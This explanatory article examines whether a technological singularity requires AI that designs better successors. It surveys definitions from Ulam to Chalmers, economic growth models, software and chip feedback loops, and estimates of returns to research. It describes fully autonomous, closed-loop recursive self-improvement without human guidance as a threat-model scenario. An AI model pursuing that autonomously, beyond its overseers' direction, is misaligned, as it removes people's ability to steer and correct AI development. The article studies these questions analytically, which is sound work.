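# Does the technological singularity require AI that improves its own successors, and is anyone building such AI?

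## What is meant by the singularity and by AI that improves itself?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast, or is driven so much by greater-than-human intelligence, that nobody living before it can foresee life after it. Since the 1950s, writers have used the word for several different events. The best-known version is the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an accelerating pace. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a related process in which an AI system helps make a more capable successor, which then does the same. In 2026, most discussion of RSI concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. What "self-improvement" can mean for these models depends on how developers build them.

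### How developers build and run a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce a reply, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes the probabilities using its weights, billions of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the calculation influences the next. Engineers write the code that defines the calculation's structure and start the weights at random values, which training then adjusts.

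Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each fragment of an enormous body of text and computer code from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more probable. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as maths problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a test. A grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

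Running a trained model to get output is called inference. It uses computing power every time but ordinarily doesn't change the model's weights. If a chatbot corrects its own mistake during a conversation, that answer improves, but the next user gets the same weights. A language model usually improves through a new round of training that produces new weights, not by rewriting itself while it runs. "Claude improves Claude" therefore means that one model helped develop another.

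An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, for example by writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. The scaffold is the program around the model that makes this possible, including its tools, memory and standing instructions. A better scaffold can make the same weights more useful without the expense of training. Researchers often measure agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

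Developers can make models more capable by using more compute, the computing power that goes into training, experiments and inference, or through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute or more capability for the same compute. If a new training method reaches last year's test score with half the compute, a company can save the other half or use it to train a stronger model. The distinction matters for self-improvement because an AI system that writes code and runs experiments can contribute directly to algorithmic progress, whereas more compute depends on chip factories and power stations.

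### Rival meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. In Ulam's paraphrase, these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam recorded only that one sentence about the idea. It describes how progress appears, but doesn't mention thinking machines or name a mechanism.

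A few years later, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

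Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the event "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines it by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in a computer or by some other route. At that point, Vinge writes, the old models of the world fail and "a new reality rules". He thought von Neumann's remark was still about normal progress, and that normal progress alone would leave humanity with a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030.

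The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version is closer to von Neumann's. Anders Sandberg summarizes Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The law treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage provides the methods for building the next, so the speed and cost-effectiveness of the process grow exponentially. Success also attracts resources, which increases the rate of exponential growth. When one approach reaches its limits, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, another replaces it and exponential growth continues. No single invention starts the process, and in a sense it has been running since life began.

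Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). For each school, he stated a core claim and a strong claim.

He put Kurzweil in the school of Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI, with fair precision.

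Vinge's school is the Event Horizon. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on human intelligence the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong form, nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being that smart. Yudkowsky's illustration is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer: to know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level. (A weaker player can still predict that it will win, so even this example leaves room for some kinds of forecast.)

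The Intelligence Explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom in a critical mass of uranium causes more than one other to split. The process then produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits.

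The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly conflict. Suppose a forecaster predicts what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that no such forecast is possible. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that progress will be far faster than forecast, because the minds doing the chip research will no longer run at the speed of human neurons. Evidence for a smooth exponential trend therefore does not support the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, and may count against it.

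Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings found in the literature. Three of them match Yudkowsky's schools. Another is the creation of superintelligence, whether or not it improves itself, and another is technology in general speeding up its own development. Some writers mean a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthuman or artificial minds succeeding humanity. Others mean a crisis that growing complexity and interconnection eventually cause. Still others mean the point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve. Yudkowsky had already complained that this usage names a date without explaining why the date would matter.

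In the ninth meaning, the literal one, the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time. Sandberg reports that few if any people find this plausible. He regrets that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume everyone means this and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Of the nine definitions, only that of the intelligence explosion includes AI, or any other intelligent system, improving itself.

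Some economists define the singularity by the rate of economic growth, without reference to intelligence. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, 2026) includes a 2021 definition from William Nordhaus, who places the singularity at the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. Robin Hanson (2008) used the same word for much faster growth, in which a world economy that now doubles about every 15 years would double every week to month. Growth of 20 percent a year doubles output in a little under four years, while doubling every month multiplies it about four thousand times in one year.

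The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) uses a general definition that helps to distinguish such claims, taken from a 2012 volume edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The version Thorstad attacks is similar to Good's. In it, the general intelligence of artificial agents grows through recursive self-improvement, and the discontinuity comes when machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control human destiny. Thorstad treats economic claims like Nordhaus's as a separate, weaker family that merits serious consideration.

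Growth can be "accelerated" in absolute or relative terms. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 grows by a larger amount each time but by the same percentage. Exponential growth like this accelerates only in absolute terms, and it can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would need twenty years. For this reason, most authors who model an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. In a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in less than 18 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

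The growth also has to last. World population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth then slowed, and demographers now expect the population to level off. Growth in AI capability could likewise accelerate for a while, satisfying the middle part of the three-part form, and then slow without causing a break in history.

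Put into this form, the older definitions differ in substance. In von Neumann's, the quantity is technology and the human way of life, and Ulam's sentence is clearest about the break. Vinge's definition depends more on a threshold, the point where some mind exceeds the human level, than on any particular curve. Kurzweil says a lot about growth, but no point on a smooth exponential differs from the others, so the break has to come from something other than the shape of the curve. Good's version is the only one in which the machine's own design work drives the growth.

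### Three degrees of self-improvement

The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 of a "seed AI", a system designed for self-understanding and self-modification, the self was one program editing its own workings. With language models, the nearest thing to a self is a product line, in which a company uses each model to help build the next. The new model has different weights and may have a different design. Building it also takes people, computers and money, and cases differ in how much of the work the AI does.

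A taxonomy by the research group Epoch AI divides that work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies this taxonomy to the company's own staff. A model can be excellent at building code and running tests and still contribute almost nothing to deciding what to work on.

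At the lowest degree, people do the research and use an AI model for parts of it, such as writing a function or finding a bug. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next (Associated Press report, published in Fortune as *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026).

At the next level, AI does most of the work under human direction. Agents write the code, run the experiments and report back, while people choose the goals and judge the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes such a future, in which AI development is substantially automated but humans still set the research directions. In this scenario, the ability humans contribute longest is research taste, the judgment about which problems, experiments and results are worth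 pursuing. People could put in a tiny share of the hours and still control the direction of the research.

In the closed loop, AI does every step of making its successor, including choosing what to work on. Many writers use "recursive self-improvement" only for this. Herb Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance", and Anthropic defines it as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Even then, in Anthropic's account, people would move to overseeing and checking the automated laboratory, and the supply of compute would limit its pace.

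The line between directed work and a closed loop is somewhat blurred, because a closed loop can be possible long before anyone would want to use it. In a 2026 essay that Cunningham quotes, Ajeya Cotra proposed milestones for AI in any sector of the economy. "Adequacy" is when AIs can just barely produce the sector's output without humans. "Parity" is when removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing all the people. "Supremacy" is when removing the people would make the sector more productive. In AI research, a closed loop is already possible at adequacy, but it would progress more slowly than a laboratory that kept its staff. A company that wanted faster research would have no reason to close the loop until supremacy.

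The degree of automation also does not determine how fast AI improves. Researchers at the evaluation organisation METR (2026) point out that some definitions of recursive self-improvement depend on autonomy and others on the strength of the feedback. Some people apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to full autonomy. Full autonomy and strong feedback can each occur without the other. A fully automated laboratory might make smaller gains with each generation and stall, while a laboratory full of people might use AI so well that its progress accelerates for years. The METR researchers stopped using the term in a technical sense and instead study whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". In another text that Cunningham quotes,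 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, keeps the term but distinguishes two versions. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, AI companies' own productivity begins to show a compounding speed-up.

Leading AI developers also define AI that improves itself differently, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. Some count any feedback from AI to the improvement of models, while others count only fully autonomous work. The same report said Anthropic had announced that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Such work would fit the broader definition but not the narrower one, because humans supervise it.

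If any feedback is enough, this is recursive self-improvement, and it would have been even at 2%. It does not qualify if the term requires full autonomy, and even 95% would not qualify while people still picked the tasks and supervised the work. The 26% is not enough to apply Clark's prosaic definition, or the one that requires faster-than-exponential growth, because it is a share of the work at one moment. Applying either definition also requires knowing how much faster the company now produces better models, and whether each new model adds more speed than the one before.

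Much apparent disagreement about where AI stands comes from describing different degrees of self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about systems that can fully design and develop their own successors. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in today's systems, a line quoted in the DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI*. Both statements can be true of the same model, since OpenAI reserves the phrase "full RSI" for the highest degree of self-improvement.

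## Does a singularity require AI that designs better AI?

The answer depends on which event "singularity" refers to. Self-improvement is required, or necessary, for a singularity if none could happen without it, and sufficient if it would cause one by itself. A condition can be one without the other. For example, a fire needs oxygen, but oxygen alone doesn't start a fire.

Good defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of machines designing better machines, so self-improvement is necessary by definition. Superhuman machines that arrived in some other way would be a different event. Good needed a separate argument to show that the chain, once started, would keep going.

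### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

Few people would deny Good's starting point, that designing machines takes intellect, although perhaps nobody will ever build his ultraintelligent machine. The step from one better machine to an explosion is doubtful. A single improved successor would not be an explosion, so the process has to repeat. One machine creates a second, which creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good leaves this repetition implicit.

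The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing steps. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
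3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are more cautious than those in most predictions of a singularity. Each line also includes the exception "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

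Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI, neither of which involves AI designing AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, meaning one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Emulated brains running on fast hardware might still help their makers find another method. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, because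 developers could improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. Language models have so far been extendible in this way. Someone who rejects this step would have to hold that human intelligence is near a ceiling, or that people's ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level, and either would be quite a coincidence. The people who built the AI could do all the extending themselves, so this step doesn't require AI that designs better AI.

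Chalmers's argument requires AI to design AI only in the step from AI+ to AI++. He imagines a series that starts with the first machine more intelligent than any human. That machine builds a successor, which builds another, and each exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least as much as the first machine exceeded its own creator's. The series continues only if more intelligent systems are also correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

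The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because intelligent systems don't always make good designers. Returns could also diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If that pattern continued, AI would keep designing better AI forever, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Self-improvement alone is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly and explicitly includes cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out.

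Chalmers replies that the thesis doesn't have to hold for every possible system or hold forever. It could hold for just a hundred rounds within one family of systems, if that were enough to reach superintelligence. The argument also needs only some ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. Programming is a plausible candidate. An explosion in programming ability would then raise other abilities only as far as they are linked to programming, and Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for scientific reasoning than for being happy.

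Even if all the premises are true, self-improvement is only one route to superintelligence. People who had extended their methods to get from AI to AI+ might keep extending them until they reached AI++, though probably more slowly than self-improving AI would. Chalmers wouldn't call that a singularity, even though it would produce superintelligence, because he reserves the word for an explosion through Good's recursive mechanism.

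### If superhuman AI comes first

If people alone built a machine that was better than them at all intellectual work, including designing AI, then AI self-improvement might come after superhuman AI without having caused it.

If human developers can extend their methods past the human level, they can build superhuman AI without AI that improves itself. An AI that outdoes people at everything would also outdo them at AI research, but its owners could keep it from doing that research, which in Chalmers's terms would be a defeater.

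It is less clear whether the machine could design something more intelligent than itself. Chalmers reasons that it could, because a better designer than humans could design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design, and humans designed this machine. The reasoning works if a "better designer" can find designs people never could. If it only reaches the same designs sooner, the machine speeds up progress without exceeding what people could eventually design.

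Good compared the machine with any one person, "however clever", but large teams develop today's leading models. A machine that is better than each member of a team may not be better than the team working together. Running many copies of the machine would narrow the gap, given enough computing power.

Good evidently expected people to make the first ultraintelligent machine, so none of this contradicts him. In his account, self-improvement explains how machines then go from somewhat better than people to far better. The reply does count against the stronger claim that AI can't become superhuman until it has started to improve itself.

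Chalmers allowed that a system far below human level overall, but able to improve itself or design better systems, could in principle reach superintelligence. He wasn't sure that such systems were possible, and thought humans were the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence. As of 2026, companies use both people and AI to build AI. If one of Claude's successors ever surpasses people at all intellectual work, people and AI will have built it together.

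### Vinge's four routes and Kurzweil's general acceleration

For Vinge, the Singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which does not require self-improving AI. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, an annotated reprint of his essay, lists four ways it might happen. Developers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

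Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification." He thought it would be much easier than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested pairing people with computers in chess tournaments, and designing office networks that would make a team more effective than its members. He also considered direct links to the brain, and thought that even a connection carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, though surgeons would have to place the electrodes very precisely.

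Vinge was less consistent about what makes the event a singularity. In one passage he calls superhumanity its "essence", and in a later one he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway". If superhumanity is enough, any of the four routes will do, even without the still more intelligent successors he expected to follow. If there has to be a runaway, something must keep improving itself, though it needn't start as AI. Chalmers notes that people with enhanced brains might find further enhancements that nobody else could. He doubts this would last long, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit what it can do. Brain enhancement would then be at best the first stage of an explosion that machines continued.

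All of Vinge's routes except the biological one also depend on better computer hardware, and according to a later note, the biological route depends on it indirectly. When Vinge imagines a future without a Singularity, hardware progress levels off because people fail to automate hardware design. So he thought computers would have to help design computers, even where the resulting superhuman mind was partly human.

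Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, AI research is one part of a much wider process. Toolmakers have always used tools to make better tools, and AI that designs AI would be a recent example. Similar feedback can produce explosive growth without thinking machines. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which larger populations make more discoveries, discoveries support larger populations, and both become infinite at a finite date.

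Sandberg's "linear takeover" shows that a Vinge-style singularity needs no feedback. In this scenario, human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises by the same amount every year. People are less sensitive to differences between minds below the human level, so little seems to happen for a long time. The machines then cross the fairly narrow human range and keep improving. The arrival of superhuman machines could feel very sudden even if human engineers had worked at a steady pace.

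### Economic growth without limit

Economists define a singularity in terms of economic output, so a machine's intelligence matters only through its effect on output. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks whether better information technology could push growth past 20% a year. His answer depends on how easily information can replace other things, such as labour or physical goods, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, buyers shift so strongly towards whatever is getting cheaper that its share of their spending grows. If it is below one, that share shrinks, and most spending eventually goes to things that are hard to improve.

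On the consumers' side, Nordhaus imagines an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, consumers gradually shift almost all their spending to information, and total growth climbs towards 10%. That would be extraordinary by historical standards but still below his threshold for a singularity.

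Growth can explode on the production side. Nordhaus simulates an economy with a fixed amount of labour, in which computers and other "information capital" become 10% more productive every year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Producers increasingly rely on information capital, which they make using more information capital, and growth accelerates. It becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year, even as workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

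No machine does any research in this simulation. Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. Self-improving AI is therefore not necessary for a singularity in Nordhaus's sense. Nordhaus also looked for early signs in American economic data, and five of his seven tests were negative. The exceptions were the rising share of income going to capital and the rising share of information technology in the capital stock. Extending those trends put the threshold about a century away or more. But his data ended around 2014, so they exclude any effects language models have had since.

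In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given date, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They work through four cases, which differ in how much research the machines have to do.

In the mildest case, machines take over every task in producing goods, including more machines. Suppose the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and a machine produces a fifth of its own value each year. The stock of machines then grows by 5% a year, ignoring wear. When better technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 10% a year. Steady technological progress therefore makes growth ever faster, a Type I explosion. Human scientists could make all of that progress, so this case does not need automated AI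 research.

A Type II explosion follows if machines take over all research, even if people still make all the goods, provided that existing ideas make new ones easier to find. New ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more machines, and more machines produce more ideas. The automated research includes every kind of research, and the equations don't treat AI research separately. Individual machines also don't need to become more intelligent, because the loop can run on their growing numbers.

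Partial automation can be enough when machines and people can replace each other fairly easily (an elasticity of exactly one). Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and doubling the stock of ideas makes research about 41% more productive. A Type II explosion then occurs if the same doubling raises the output of goods by more than about 41%. If machines did none of the research, the condition could not hold while people still did any of the production. (In a copy of the article on his website, Charles Jones marks the last step of the published proof as wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.) When machines and people replace each other less easily, scarce human labour limits growth, and a labour-free explosion requires machines to do all the tasks.

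Self-improving AI is central only to the remaining case, in which an AI improves its own cognitive ability. Under favourable assumptions, that ability becomes infinite in finite time. But if physical tasks are essential to production, unlimited thinking has only a modest direct effect on output, and the AI must also find ways to make physical work vastly more productive. This may not be possible for every process. Physical law limits how efficient a power plant can be, for example, however intelligent its designer. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. So even a true intelligence explosion might not be enough for a singularity as defined economically.

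Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed several strands of this literature, reach a similar view. They argue that fully automating production, so that machines can make copies of themselves, would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another route, in which machines can do a wider range of tasks as data and capital accumulate. This produces more data and capital, and output becomes unbounded in finite time. If only data or only capital accumulates, growth stays finite.

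The tasks that machines can't do determine much of the timing of explosive growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that income becomes infinite in about two centuries if machines eventually do every task, but that growth slows in the long run if people permanently keep some tasks. Explosive growth takes decades to arrive even in their most favourable scenario.

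### Software, chip design and chip production

"AI that designs better AI" can mean several things, because AI depends on both software and chips. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which make better AI on the same chips. In the chip design loop, AI designs chips that do more computing for the same cost. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. A new training method can run on existing machines immediately, whereas a new chip design has to be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build. The software loop is the closest to what Good described, and the one a company could take furthest without waiting for the rest of the economy.

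Older writers made a similar division. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose human-level AIs design computer chips and need two years of their own working time to double chip speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The doubling times add up to four years, by which point speed has in theory passed every finite level. Solomonoff also discussed what Chalmers calls a population explosion, a rapid growth in the number of AIs doing research. The chip production loop would make roughly this possible.

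Some of these loops lead to a singularity only on some definitions. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. Vinge does, but he calls a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity" and doubts that it is a good guide to stronger kinds. He suggests that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not reach one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. The distinction between speed and intelligence matters less for output, because a million fast human-level workers can do a great deal of work. Ord says that some recent models of the software loop more precisely describe a "labour explosion", because they measure how efficiently AI runs and not how intelligent it is, although AI that could also raise its own intelligence would presumably do at least as well.

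The loops can reinforce one another. In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), advances in one research sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years when machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it takes about two centuries with every task automated. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how quickly machines could take over the tasks that still hold growth back. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

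## When would each round of improvement come faster than the last?

When AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement adds research effort, which brings the next one sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one takes more effort. Each round comes faster than the last if research effort grows faster than the effort an improvement requires.

A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how either effect can be the stronger one. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers hold enough new ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months,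 and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. AI is still improving AI, but each round takes 50% longer than the last and progress gradually dies out.

Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third takes little more than a month. The doublings keep getting shorter, and in the model infinitely many fit into the first eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, twice as many researchers would write them, so every doubling would take the same two months.

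### The standard model

Economists have a more general version of this model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research across a whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute, and let R be the research effort at a given time. Then:

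growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate here is proportional, like a percentage per year, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. Economists usually expect λ to be less than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

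While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If β is above zero, a company with a fixed staff sees its growth rate fall, and it has to keep adding researchers to hold the rate steady. Suppose AI then takes over all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A now doubles the amount of AI labour those chips provide, so R equals A times some constant c. Putting that into the equation gives:

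growth rate of A = k × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling comes faster than the last. If the two are equal, the growth rate doesn't depend on A, and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Researchers usually state the condition for faster doublings as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. So r can be above 1 even when every new idea is harder to find than the last, as long as the difficulty rises slowly enough.

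### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 12 months and λ is 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long. Three values of β give three very different histories:

| | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
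| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 40 months | 10 years | 1,023 years |

With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. The times add up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, when A becomes infinite. The first ten doublings, which raise software about a thousandfold, take just under 40 months, and the infinitely many that remain take the last five or six weeks.

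When r is close to 1, it matters less at first whether it is above or below. In the same example, a thousandfold gain takes a little under eight years if r is 1.1 and about fourteen and a half years if r is 0.9. For several years an observer would have trouble telling the two cases apart, even though progress eventually explodes in the first and stalls in the second.

The speed of the first doubling also matters, and r does not determine it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and suggested that a large workforce of AI researchers might cut that to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but the software still becomes about thirty times more efficient in the first year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

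No real system would reach infinity. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models thinks one would. He treats the equation as a good description over some range, beyond which an effect it leaves out dominates.

Software improvements would run into several limits. Each chip presumably has a best possible algorithm, and as AI approached it, r would fall towards zero. Developers may have no training data for some skills. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.

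These limits could be a long way off. Forethought argues that they're unlikely to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research, because humans are probably only the first species on Earth clever enough for science, not the cleverest possible. Developers will also probably train that AI with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so training could become much more efficient. This is a reasonable argument that AI has room to improve, but weaker evidence that r stays above 1 until AI reaches the limits.

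### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the growing research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency grew by 30% a year while effort grew by 20%, r would be about 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs have grown, AI that supplies those inputs should improve faster and faster.

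The best data come from computer chess. Volunteers who develop Stockfish, a leading free chess program, test proposed changes and estimate how many rating points each one adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests as a measure of research effort. It estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below the dividing line, but the error is large enough that the true value could be above it.

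For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement, and it measured effort by counting the authors who published in each field. The central estimates, as quoted by Forethought, are 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. All four are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

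Some of these numbers also measure the wrong thing. The toy model depends on AI becoming cheaper to run, but the computer vision figure concerns the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much data a system needs. Still, all of the numbers are much higher than the equivalent for the American economy, which Epoch AI puts at about 0.25 and an earlier study at about 0.32.

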